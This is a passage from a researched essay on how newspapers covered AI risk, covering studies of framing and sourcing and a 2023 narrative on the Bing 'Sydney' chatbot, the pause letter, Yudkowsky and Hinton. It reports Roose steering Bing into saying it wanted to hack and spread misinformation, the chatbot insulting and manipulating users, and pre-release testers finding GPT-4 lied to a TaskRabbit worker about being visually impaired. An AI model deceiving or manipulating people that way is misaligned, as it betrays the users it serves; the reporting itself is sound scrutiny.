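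Newspapers tended to be vague when they raised the fear that AI could threaten human existence. Chuan and colleagues classed 34 of their 399 articles as mainly about threats from AI. They also scored how specifically each article described a risk. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses and loss of privacy scored highest. The threat to human existence and the "runaway train" scored low, probably because these dangers had no victims to interview.

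A year before ChatGPT, the most common complaint about AI in the articles Vicsek and colleagues studied was that it did not work very well, which appeared in 53 percent of them. Worries about power and regulation came next (27 percent), followed by bias and inequality (25 percent) and surveillance (20 percent). Unforeseen or runaway risks appeared in 9 percent, and the threat to humanity's existence in only a few articles. Almost no articles used the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence," and those that did tended to criticize them as hype.

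*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined online news about AI in general, not only ChatGPT, from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find articles that described AI's effects, summarize the harmful effects and sort them into seven types. On 300 harms that people had also sorted, the model scored 0.90 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

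The US part of the sample contains 7,983 articles from 69 websites. Allaham and colleagues grouped the sites by political leaning using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. The table gives the share of articles that mentioned each type of harm, and one article could mention several.

| Type of harm | All US sites | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37% | 37% | 26% |
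| Malicious actors and misuse | 31% | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | 25% | 36% |
| Misinformation | 20% | 22% | 21% |

This does not show that right-leaning sites worried more about racial discrimination, because their articles in that category included complaints that Google's Gemini had depicted the founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-leaning sites wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. On AI safety, left-leaning sites tended to describe unreliable chatbots with crude safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about machines that might annihilate humanity. Allaham and colleagues support these contrasts with examples but give no counts.

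The results are weak evidence about the major newspapers. Paywalls and dead pages kept the team from reading more than 17.5 percent of the articles it had found. The Times and the Post together supplied 869 of the US articles, while Forbes alone supplied 836. The right-leaning group has fewer than 500 articles, many from small opinion sites such as Hot Air and NewsBusters.

The study does not provide a usable figure for extinction risk either. About 20 percent of the US articles fell under AI safety, failures and limitations, but that category includes both AI that pursues its own goals and software that makes mistakes. The instructions to the model also define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI and problems of fairness, in the same words as the ethics category, apparently because of a copying error. The model may well have followed the label rather than the definition, but nobody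 can tell from the published results.

### One paragraph, coded several ways

Fast and Horvitz give an example that shows how much depends on such rules. In it, a quoted claim that AI "has great potential to benefit humanity in many ways" is followed by a warning that a link with weapons "could set off a backlash" and hold the technology back. The search picks up the paragraph because it contains the phrase "artificial intelligence".

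Three workers then read the paragraph separately. Each rates how relevant it is to AI and how optimistic it is, and ticks any hopes or concerns it expresses from a list. Suppose the optimism ratings are 4, 3 and 3. Their average is 3.33, just above the midpoint, so the paragraph counts as optimistic. One worker might also tick the concern about military uses of AI, while the other two leave it blank because the paragraph expresses worry about AI's reputation and doesn't mention anyone being killed.

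If one vote is enough, the paragraph counts as expressing a military concern. The whole article then counts too, because it needs only one such paragraph, and it adds to that year's percentage. If the rule requires two votes, the concern is not counted.

Fast and Horvitz tested this choice by reviewing every paragraph that at least one worker had marked as a military concern and deciding for themselves which labels were correct.

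| Votes required | Labelled paragraphs that were correct | Genuine paragraphs that the rule kept |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

The 100 percent in the first row is automatic, because the researchers did not check paragraphs that no worker had marked. They chose to count a concern if even one worker marked it, because they thought concerns were too scarce in the data to discard any.

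Nobody has tested whether the same error rates hold for the loss-of-control label. If they do, about 187 of its 231 paragraphs are genuine, and a two-vote rule would have produced a count of about 110 from the same newspapers, a three-vote rule about 34. The upward trend is more reliable than the count because the same rule applied to every year, but there are so few paragraphs a year that a handful of votes could still change the trend.

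Changing the categories has as large an effect as changing the votes. Fast and Horvitz treat AI weapons as a concern. Cools and colleagues usually found AI weapons under the frame "Ethics", which they class as neutral. Nguyen and Hekman searched for words linked to four "data risks": biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation. The paragraph contains none of the sample words they list, such as "privacy" or "cyber-attack", so their search would probably find no risk in it.

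The "Frankenstein monster" frame sounds the closest to loss of control, but it is also the easiest to misread. Cools and colleagues define it as a crucial threat to humankind or to what it means to be human, yet their example is a machine that takes over jobs, and they found the frame especially often in articles about work. Fast and Horvitz would classify the same article as harm to employment. A count of Frankenstein articles is therefore poor evidence that newspapers were obsessed with robot uprisings, because it includes many stories about layoffs.

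### Hype, fear or balance

Vicsek and colleagues conclude that AI was not in a phase of hype in the three newspapers they studied. Grand promises were rare, usually a sentence or two tied to someone with a stake in the product, and disappointment was more common. In one article the Times called IBM's Watson, a system that had once beaten human quiz champions, a "sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype". The result depends partly on their definition of hype, which required both extravagantly positive language and rising coverage. Frightening predictions about an all-powerful machine, which some scholars call "doomsday hype", may exaggerate the technology just as much, but the definition excluded them, so the finding doesn't show whether newspapers oversold AI's dangers. Vicsek and colleagues saw little doomsday hype in the year they studied and think it grew after ChatGPT.

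"Cost" is just as broad a term, covering both complaints that AI is clumsy and warnings that it is dangerous, which are nearly opposite criticisms. The Times discussed AI's technical limits more often than the other two papers did, so it could be among the more critical papers and still give readers little reason to fear a powerful system.

A single study can also find both alarming themes and a mostly positive tone. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a small University of Delaware study of three major newspapers and a cable news network, found that a "runaway science" frame was one of the two most common in AI coverage, but that most stories were positive. A cheerful article about a new robot may well open with a Terminator joke, for example. Researchers could therefore cite the study as evidence of either alarmism or boosterism.

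The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes research by João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen on AI coverage around ChatGPT's release. They studied the Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. All three papers commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. They presented its arrival as certain and its direction as undecided, which Magalhães and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability" rather than simply hype or fear. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of big technology companies, and that the papers could, and arguably should, have given more space to people who have long called for radical resistance to how companies are developing and rolling out AI. The summary gives no sample size or percentages, so it can help interpret the other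 studies' numbers but can't be used to correct them.

The counts also do not reliably separate reporting from opinion. The most alarming line that Vicsek and colleagues quote from the Post, about having "spawned something we cannot govern", comes from an opinion column. So does a passage by the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell urging the media not to fall for "seemingly magical AI systems". The Post's critical score therefore partly reflects whom its opinion editors published, and is a weaker measure of what its reporters investigated.

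None of these studies covers 2025 or 2026, so they offer no comparable figures for the surge of September 2026. Vicsek and colleagues counted articles through the end of 2024 but coded the content only of articles from the year before ChatGPT. Allaham and colleagues' collection stops in October 2024. A count to test the main complaints about today's coverage would need to use the full text of the paywalled newspapers, separate columns from reporting, and label loss of control separately from job losses, weapons and faulty software.

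## Who is quoted in AI stories, and what reporters know

A newspaper's choice of subjects explains part of the tone of its AI coverage, and its choice of sources may explain another part. Researchers in Britain and the US who have counted the people in AI stories agree that company staff are the largest group, though its size depends on whether they count people, articles or mentions.

### The share from industry

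The best-known count of sources in AI stories, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), covers eight months of reporting in six mainstream UK outlets. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry supplied 33 percent of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior staff. That was nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. Elon Musk appeared in 12 percent of the articles.

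The press release gives industry's 33 percent as a share of articles, but Nielsen makes clear in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that it is a share of unique sources. Academics made up about 17 percent of the sources and government between 5 and 6 percent, which leaves more than 40 percent from other groups. Industry therefore prompted stories much more often than it supplied the people in them. A product launch gives an editor a reason to run a story, and the reporter may then call all sorts of people.

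Vicsek and colleagues recorded who appeared in each of their 208 US articles from the year before ChatGPT. Many articles cited people from several groups, so the counts in the table add up to more than 208.

| Source cited | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current company or business staff | 155 | 30% | 51% |
| Researcher or engineer outside companies | 134 | 34% | 43% |
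| Government official or politician | 35 | 63% | 14% |
| Former company employee | 32 | 56% | 31% |
| Activist | 8 | 88% | 13% |

Three-quarters of the articles cited someone from a company, and 4 percent cited an activist. Articles that cited outside researchers were less critical than one might expect, partly because university researchers often talk to the press about systems they are building.

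Vicsek and colleagues therefore sorted the articles again by whether the people cited had a stake in the product under discussion, regardless of who employed them. Of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake, 71 percent focused mostly on benefits. The share was 46 percent for the 115 articles that cited both kinds of people, and 12 percent for the 41 that cited nobody with a stake.

Some of the link between source and tone must come from the event being covered. A product launch is usually good news, and reporters naturally call the company behind it. A Senate hearing on biased software is bad news, and senators will be in the story whatever the reporter thinks of them. Adding a critic to every story might therefore not change the tone by that much.

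Reporters can also be critical without quoting a critic. About a fifth of the articles that cited only people with a stake still focused mostly on drawbacks, because the journalists raised objections themselves. The share was 38 percent in The New York Times and 7 percent in The Wall Street Journal, though both figures are based on small numbers of articles.

The New Protagonist Network, a research project that promotes more varied voices in AI coverage, analysed a sample of the Times's AI articles from January to March 2024. It found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry (Barakat 2024, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*). The rest came from government, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere. Barakat's *Selective Perspectives*, a summary on the network's site, adds that civil society organisations supplied 6 percent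 of the people quoted and 3.5 percent of those mentioned. The Times covered Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, more often than anyone else.

Neither account gives the number of articles. Three months is also a short period, and Musk's lawsuits were in the news during it. A story about one technology company suing another will quote many people from technology companies. The industry's total also includes quotations that the reporter goes on to contradict.

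Barakat's examples can also be read in more than one way. She objects that the Times called company staff "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", which she thinks makes the professor seem less authoritative. But "outside" also tells readers that the professor does not work for the company, which a careful reader would want to know. Her criticism is stronger for an article on China, competition and AI regulation, which named the industry's experts but not the civil society groups and academics who disagreed with them.

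Barakat's 67 percent happens to be almost exactly the share of opinions that Bennett traced to US government sources in the Times's coverage of the contras. Bennett counted opinions and Barakat counted people, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but they give some support to the idea that AI news relies on company chiefs the way foreign news relies on officials. Vicsek and colleagues found that company staff appeared in more than four times as many articles as politicians did.

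Research in other countries has mostly produced similar findings. Nielsen cites a Canadian study that found newspapers covering AI more as business than as science, with very few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was positive and framed AI in economic terms. People in the technology industry tend to have the opposite impression. Nielsen says many computer scientists complain in private of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with killer robots, and he mentions the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented what she calls an "AI panic" in some of the press. Both views can be fair, since a few alarming stories make a stronger impression than many routine ones about products.

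Most of these studies are small because people have to read every article. Columbia Journalism Review's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits* describes an attempt to speed this up. Researchers had seven generative AI models extract quotes from Times and Associated Press articles, and some had accuracy scores in the mid to high nineties. With a reliable tool, a newsroom could check every week how much it relies on one type of source, and outsiders could repeat Barakat's count over years instead of months.

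### Which academics reporters call

Academic sources seem to offer a way out of this dependence. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, by Brennen and three colleagues, examines which academics appear in the news. They searched Google Scholar for people with university email addresses who listed AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks as their field. They then took the 150 most cited in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US, and counted how often each appeared alongside AI keywords in 34 British and 80 American news outlets between 1980 and September 2019.

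| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mentions going to the ten most mentioned scholars | 76.9% | 70% |
| Scholars with no mentions at all | 61.7% | 56% |
| Scholars with an industry affiliation | 20 of 150 | 29 of 150 |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Their share of academic citations | 15% | 19.3% |

More than half of the leading researchers in each country had never appeared in an AI story in these outlets. Across both countries, 12 people had more than 30 mentions each. They received 64 percent of all the mentions but 6 percent of the academic citations. Nine of them had strong ties to industry, and two were philosophers. Among these 300 scholars, how often other academics cited someone's work did not predict how often the press mentioned them.

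The factsheet's statistical model estimates that industry-affiliated scholars received 20.6 times as many mentions as other scholars in the US, and 34.6 times as many in the UK. The factsheet warns that the model is very uncertain, and simple division gives much smaller figures. In the US, 29 industry-affiliated scholars shared 71.9 percent of the mentions and 121 other scholars shared the rest, so the first group received about 11 times as many mentions per person. The same calculation for the UK gives between eight and nine times as many. The gap is large by either method, but the 34.6 figure is unreliable.

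Companies have been hiring prominent researchers, sometimes letting them keep a university post, so reporters may be drawn to these researchers' fame rather than their industry ties. One British journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory. The count also includes every mention of a name, so a professor who runs a company laboratory will be counted in stories about the company even if no reporter has asked for their opinion.

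Women made up 18 of the 300 scholars. In the US, eight women received 11.4 percent of the mentions, and being a woman was associated with about four times as many mentions in the statistical model. In the UK, ten women received 1.4 percent. With so few women, one or two well-known names could have produced the US result.

Habit seems to explain much of why reporters quote the same few experts. Finding a new expert takes time, and the person may turn out to be dull, slow to reply or impossible to quote. A British technology journalist told the researchers that when reporters find somebody who speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Anyone who wants a second opinion on a company's claims may therefore hear from someone the company employs, chosen from a very short list.

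### How an announcement becomes a story

Reporters depend on AI companies for information about new models. Suppose a company will release a model on a Thursday. On Monday its press office offers five reporters a briefing under embargo, which means they promise not to publish before a set hour. On Tuesday the company gives them a login for the unreleased model and its own report on how the model performed in tests. Each reporter spends an afternoon typing questions into the model. On Wednesday morning each interviews the chief executive for half an hour.

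That leaves Wednesday afternoon for outside comment. A reporter calls a university computer scientist who has not used the model and may not have seen the test results either, if the embargo forbids the reporter to share them. She makes a sensible comment about the need for independent testing, which goes into the eleventh paragraph. All five stories appear at ten on Thursday morning, and reporters elsewhere rewrite them by lunchtime. A week later she has tried the model and found a flaw in one of the tests, but the launch is no longer news.

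Nobody in this example has behaved badly. The embargo may make the stories more accurate, because without it the five reporters would race to publish within minutes of the announcement. In return, the company decides who attends, how long they have and which version of the model they try. Reporters who hope to be invited to the next launch also have some reason to stay on good terms with the press office.

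British journalists interviewed by the Reuters Institute team described similar pressures. One estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did it regularly. Reporters at tabloids and online outlets had traffic targets. One tabloid reporter described reworking information that another reporter had gathered as "bridging the line with stealing". This reuse is another reason the same few scholars keep appearing.

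The best measurements of how much exaggeration in press releases carries over into news stories, which interviews cannot show, come from British health news rather than AI coverage. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, the research papers behind them, and 668 news stories. They counted any claim stronger than the paper's as exaggeration. If a paper reported that stress and wine consumption went together, and a newspaper wrote that wine causes stress, they checked whether the university's press release had already made the causal claim.

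They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that went beyond the paper's, claims of cause and effect where the paper had found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans from research on animals or cells. Between a third and two-fifths of the press releases contained each kind. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the work on 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the percentage of news stories that exaggerated.

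| Exaggeration | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release accurate | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause and effect | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to humans | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The results for cause and effect are consistent. Fewer than one news story in five overstated the finding when the press office kept to the paper, compared with about four in five when it did not. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the link disappeared for advice because of how they defined exaggeration. Under their definition, a journalist who reported that chocolate might reduce the risk of a disease, and warned readers not to eat too much of it, would have counted as exaggerating.

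Neither team ran an experiment, so some of the link may come from the research itself. A study with an exciting implication could tempt a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. But if reporters regularly invented exaggerations, these should appear in far more than 9 to 18 percent of the stories based on accurate releases. In health news, at least, most overstatement of causes and of animal research seems to begin with the institution seeking coverage.

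Exaggerating in press releases did not clearly get universities more news coverage. In 2014 and 2015, 57 percent of the releases with overstated causal claims made the news, compared with 56 percent of the others. But a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues discuss found that newspapers were 1.5 times as likely to pick up exaggerated releases. Press offices may also respond to criticism. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that such claims became less common after the study.

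The findings may not carry over to AI. A reporter who doubts a university's press release can read the peer-reviewed paper behind it. A company that launches an AI system may publish only its own account of the tests, leaving reporters and later researchers no independent text to compare with the announcement. That could make exaggeration worse in AI news than in health news. But a specialist who has covered the same few companies for years should be harder to mislead than a general reporter working from a health press release.

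### What reporters know about AI

There is little direct evidence of how well AI reporters understand the technology. Recent surveys tend to cover how journalists use AI instead. *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and Their Newsrooms* (Thurman and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports on a survey of British journalists about adopting AI in their work. In the Future Newsrooms Study 2026, 61 percent of newsrooms offered staff no formal training in new skills, according to Press Gazette's *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*. This suggests that a reporter from another desk who has to write about AI for a day may get little help. It doesn't show how much the few reporters on an AI beat know, since they may have taught themselves a good deal.

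Newspapers have fewer specialists to cover such stories than they once did. Presenting the British findings in 2018, Brennen linked them to cuts in specialist reporting, including science and technology. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* describes the same pressure on health reporters, who have to produce more copy in less time and often use press releases without enough checking. Some newsrooms have since accepted donors' money to pay for AI reporters.

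Barakat tries to judge what Times reporters know about AI from the paper's vocabulary. In her sample the word "chatbot" appeared 180 times, while "large language models" and "natural language processing", the technologies behind chatbots, appeared fewer than 20 times. She also found that links meant to explain these terms led to articles from 2020 and 2021 that did not clearly define them. The links are a real fault, but the word count is weaker evidence, because a newspaper for general readers ought to prefer the common word, and a reporter who understands language models could still write "chatbot".

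Some AI researchers have a low opinion of the coverage. Nielsen quotes David Reid, a professor at Liverpool Hope University, who gave media reporting on AI "around two out of 10" because journalists treat AI as a single thing. He also quotes Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University, who called the coverage "sensationalised crap". These are opinions, not counts of errors. But Reid's complaint matches a weakness in the coverage of danger. If an article does not distinguish a hiring program from an experimental model, readers cannot tell which risks belong to which.

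Journalists on a panel in March 2026 made a similar complaint. The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) reports that Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, said reporters often write about "AI" without explaining which system they mean. She and Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, both thought jargon scared non-specialists away from the subject. Kao blamed "big tech narratives", stories that make AI seem so scary and complicated that people stop asking how it works. If she is right, reporters who depend heavily on industry can still produce alarming stories.

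Akshat Rathi, a climate reporter at Bloomberg, said that many AI stories include no experts, which he called a red flag. He recommended spreading the work, saying that Bloomberg's climate reporters became more effective when they began working with other desks instead of only on their own stories. The same arrangement could help with AI coverage, since a court reporter may find a lawsuit involving software that a technology reporter can explain.

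The largest newsrooms can do much more than this. Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism* describes how Times journalists investigated Grok, Musk's chatbot, after it flooded X with sexualized fake images. They collected 525,000 images and ran two computer vision models on them, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content. They found that at least 41 percent of the posts probably contained sexualized images of women. The reporters got that number without a company briefing or an outside expert, but they needed time and people who could run the models.

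Reporters with technical skill still depend on their sources, however, as William Laurence's stories about radiation showed. A knowledgeable reporter can more easily spot a weak claim but still needs access to the evidence behind it.

### What only insiders know

Often only the company that built an AI system knows how it works, which is a good reason for reporters to quote its staff, despite complaints that they do so too much. The company knows what data it used, what its internal tests found and what it plans to release next, while a professor may have only the finished product and the published report. If a newspaper cut its industry sources from two-thirds of the total to one-third, its stories might be more independent but less informative.

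The case for using company sources is strongest for loss-of-control risk. The first signs would probably appear in tests before release, and the people running those tests would see them long before any academic did. Reporters on this subject need company sources, arguably more than they have now.

Reporters may be talking to the wrong industry sources. Those in the British study were mostly chief executives and other senior staff, who are paid to speak for the company. Engineers and safety researchers may know more about a particular system and have less reason to praise it, though some have signed agreements that stopped them from talking. In the articles Vicsek and colleagues studied, former employees appeared about a fifth as often as current company staff, and the articles that cited them were much more critical. McIntyre recommends talking to the lowest-paid workers, such as data labelers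 and content moderators. She says reporters often forget these workers, who may be more willing to talk than their better-paid colleagues.

The argument is much weaker for present harms. The people affected, their lawyers and regulators know more than an executive does about what a chatbot did to a particular user or whether a hiring program turned down a qualified applicant. Reporters can sometimes collect the evidence themselves, as the Grok investigation showed. They also don't need inside access to find out whether a company kept its public promises. Kao said newsrooms publish many stories about what companies say will happen and then often fail to check whether it did.

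## 2023: the Bing chatbot and the extinction warnings in The New York Times and Time

In January 2023, Time published one of the year's first big AI investigations. Its main sources were data labellers, low-paid workers whom Niamh McIntyre thinks AI reporters forget. By June, Time and The New York Times had also published several pieces about much larger dangers, and most of those relied on the opinions of a few well-known people.

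### Time and the Kenyan data labellers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the chatbot had more than a million users within a week. Its predecessor, GPT-3, had learned to write from hundreds of billions of words on the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. OpenAI built a second program to detect such text and filter it out. The detector learned from labelled examples, so people first had to read and categorise large amounts of hateful and abusive writing.

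Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on 18 January that OpenAI had given this job to Sama, an outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya. Billy Perrigo, a Time correspondent, had hundreds of pages of internal documents from the two companies, including payslips. He also interviewed four Sama employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the labellers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Three of the employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. All four said the material had scarred them, and one described recurring visions after reading a passage about sexual abuse.

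Sama disputed much of this. Its spokesperson said the quota was 70 passages a shift, workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour, and they could see a therapist individually or in groups. OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to the filter but said pay and counselling were Sama's responsibility. Perrigo printed these replies next to the workers' accounts.

His reporting had already changed the workers' lives, in some cases for the worse. On 14 February 2022 he had revealed in Time that Sama employees were moderating Facebook posts in Nairobi for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the firm would wind down its work for OpenAI. Four employees said managers had told them the Facebook story was the reason. Sama said it was because OpenAI had asked it to collect images in illegal categories, which OpenAI called a miscommunication.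 Most of the roughly three dozen labellers moved to worse-paid work, and others lost their jobs. One told Time that the work had been "a way to provide for our families".

The labelling ended in March 2022, ten months before Time's story appeared, which was 49 days after ChatGPT's release. The chatbot's success probably explains the timing, because it made a cancelled contract with a little-known firm part of the history of a famous product. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* with Perrigo, the interviewer wrote that the story had "energized the conversation" about the AI industry's practices. The Washington Post also reported on poorly paid workers in poorer countries whose labour goes into AI.

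### Roose's two hours with Bing

At a lavish event at its headquarters on 7 February, Microsoft announced that it was adding a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. It then opened the chat feature to a small group of testers that included journalists, among them Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times. Roose wrote that week that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine, the kind of coverage companies hope for when they give reporters early access.

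On the evening of 14 February, Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours, and two days later he withdrew the endorsement. Roose (2023) wrote in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that he began with ordinary questions about the system's name and rules. He then asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that holds repressed desires. The chatbot replied that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, and later that it wanted to hack computers and spread misinformation. A message about engineering a deadly virus appeared briefly before Microsoft's safety filter deleted it. After about an hour, the chatbot said its name was Sydney and that it loved Roose, and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage.

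The column ran on the Times's front page, an unusual place for one person's account of an online chat. The paper also published the whole transcript, which is more evidence than most reporters offer. The transcript shows how much of the drama came from Roose's questions. He had suggested that a shadow self might wish to change its rules, and had asked the chatbot to be "as unfiltered as possible". Its reply about wanting to be alive began with a reminder that this was "not the real me" and "just an experiment". Roose left the reminder out of the column, though he told readers that the answer was hypothetical and that he had pushed the system out of its comfort zone.

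A chatbot like this writes by predicting which words are likely to come next in the conversation. If a user spends an hour asking about secret desires, a confession becomes a likely continuation, because the model has learned from a great deal of fiction in which machines confess. Roose gave a similar explanation. He wrote that Sydney was not sentient and could talk about hacking but not do it. He worried that such systems might learn to influence their users, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful ways".

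Roose's conversation alone could not show how often the chatbot behaved this way, but NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* reported that many testers had had strange exchanges with it. The chatbot had compared another technology reporter, Matt O'Brien, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. These accounts showed that a product Microsoft planned to release widely could produce hostile or manipulative text that its makers did not want and could not fully explain. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose before the column appeared that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love for him.

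Scott called the conversation "part of the learning process" and said the company might experiment with shorter chats. Mollman (2023) described Microsoft and OpenAI hurrying to reassure the public two days after the column. By 21 February Microsoft had limited how many exchanges a user could have with the chatbot, because long sessions could confuse the underlying model. The chatbot now declined to continue when a user asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

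### The complaint on Microsoft's forum

Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had reported the same behaviour on Microsoft's support forum three months earlier, on 23 November 2022, according to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023). She wrote that a chatbot named Sydney had become rude after she compared it to a robot. When she threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen to her or believe her, and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the messages were genuine, but they closely resemble those that Roose and others received.

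Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, reported that another user wrote that the bot should be removed or completely fixed. A customer service representative on the forum did not understand the post and asked whether it was about Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, claimed on 19 February 2023 that a year of trials in several markets had produced no complaints of this kind, but later conceded that his team seemed to have overlooked a few. Yet The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reported that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive responses dating back to November. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the people adjusting the models never told Parakhin why.

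Scott had also told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true of laboratories, but Microsoft had been testing earlier chat models on users in India since late 2020, and the problem had turned up in those tests.

| Starting point | Date | Lag to Roose's column, 16 February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft begins testing chat models in India | Late 2020 | More than two years |
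| Gupta's complaint on the forum | 23 November 2022 | 85 days |
| Microsoft announces the new Bing | 7 February 2023 | 9 days |

The 85 days separate the first known public trace of the behaviour from a prominent story about it. Roose did not mention Gupta's post, which drew wider attention only after Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at the data-mapping company Nomic, pointed it out on social media on 20 February. Mollman's article about the post appeared on 24 February, 93 days after Gupta wrote it.

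Reporters deserve little blame for most of that time. The post was public but obscure, and few people outside Microsoft had reason to search for a chatbot named Sydney until testers exposed the code name. On 14 February, Roose told the chatbot that the name had been "widely reported", and Schmidt found the thread only six days later. *20th February 2023* (Willison, 2023), a post on a programmer's blog, quoted the thread the same day. The forum has since gone offline, and the complaint survives only in an archived copy.

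### The pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay

The next warnings mainly concerned systems that nobody had built yet. On 29 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that studies threats to humanity's survival, released an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had launched GPT-4 earlier that month. More than 1,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

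The New York Times covered the letter as news in *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* (2023), and a website that records changes to articles kept the first two versions. The first summarised the letter and named some famous signatories, but had no quotes from interviews. The second, about an hour later, was far longer. It explained how language models work and quoted Gary Marcus, an academic and entrepreneur who had signed the letter. Marcus has long complained that AI systems are unreliable, and he was more worried about disinformation and bad medical advice than about extinction.

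The second version also contained the story's only concrete evidence of danger. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, outside researchers testing it got it to suggest ways of buying illegal guns online and making dangerous substances from household items. They also found that it could hire a person through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a visual impairment. This was evidence of misuse and deception, but it fell some way short of evidence for extinction. The story then stated that OpenAI had changed GPT-4 so that it no longer did these things, without naming a source or reporting that anyone outside the company had checked.

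Neither version quoted anyone who opposed a pause. Both led with Musk, as did the Reuters story that KSL ran as *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*. A famous name attracts readers but also encourages them to judge the letter by that person's motives, and Musk's soon came into question. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) noted that he was later reported to be backing his own rival to ChatGPT.

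On the day the letter appeared, Time published an opinion essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of superhuman AI for about two decades. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he had refused to sign because the letter understated the problem. It focused on machines that competed with people, but he thought the decisive moment would come when machines became more intelligent than people. He believed that nobody was ready for that and that everyone would die if the work continued, so he wanted governments to shut it down.

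He supported this with argument, not test results, and an essay does not have to include an opponent's reply. The Times's news story had spent only a few sentences on the belief that AI could destroy humanity, whereas Time published a whole essay by one of that belief's most committed defenders. Newspapers had divided their coverage of genetically modified crops between reporters and outside writers in much the same way.

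The essay drew more attention than most magazine opinion pieces. One reader who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that it had come up at a White House press briefing. Another was appalled that a prominent member of their community wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes on countries that allowed powerful AI, including nuclear powers. Yudkowsky's proposal was controversial even within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts preventing human extinction among its main causes.

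### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had helped develop neural networks, the technology behind chatbots, and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He was 75, and he told the paper that part of him now regretted his life's work. The resignation of someone so prominent gave editors a news event to report, a person to photograph and a change of mind to explain.

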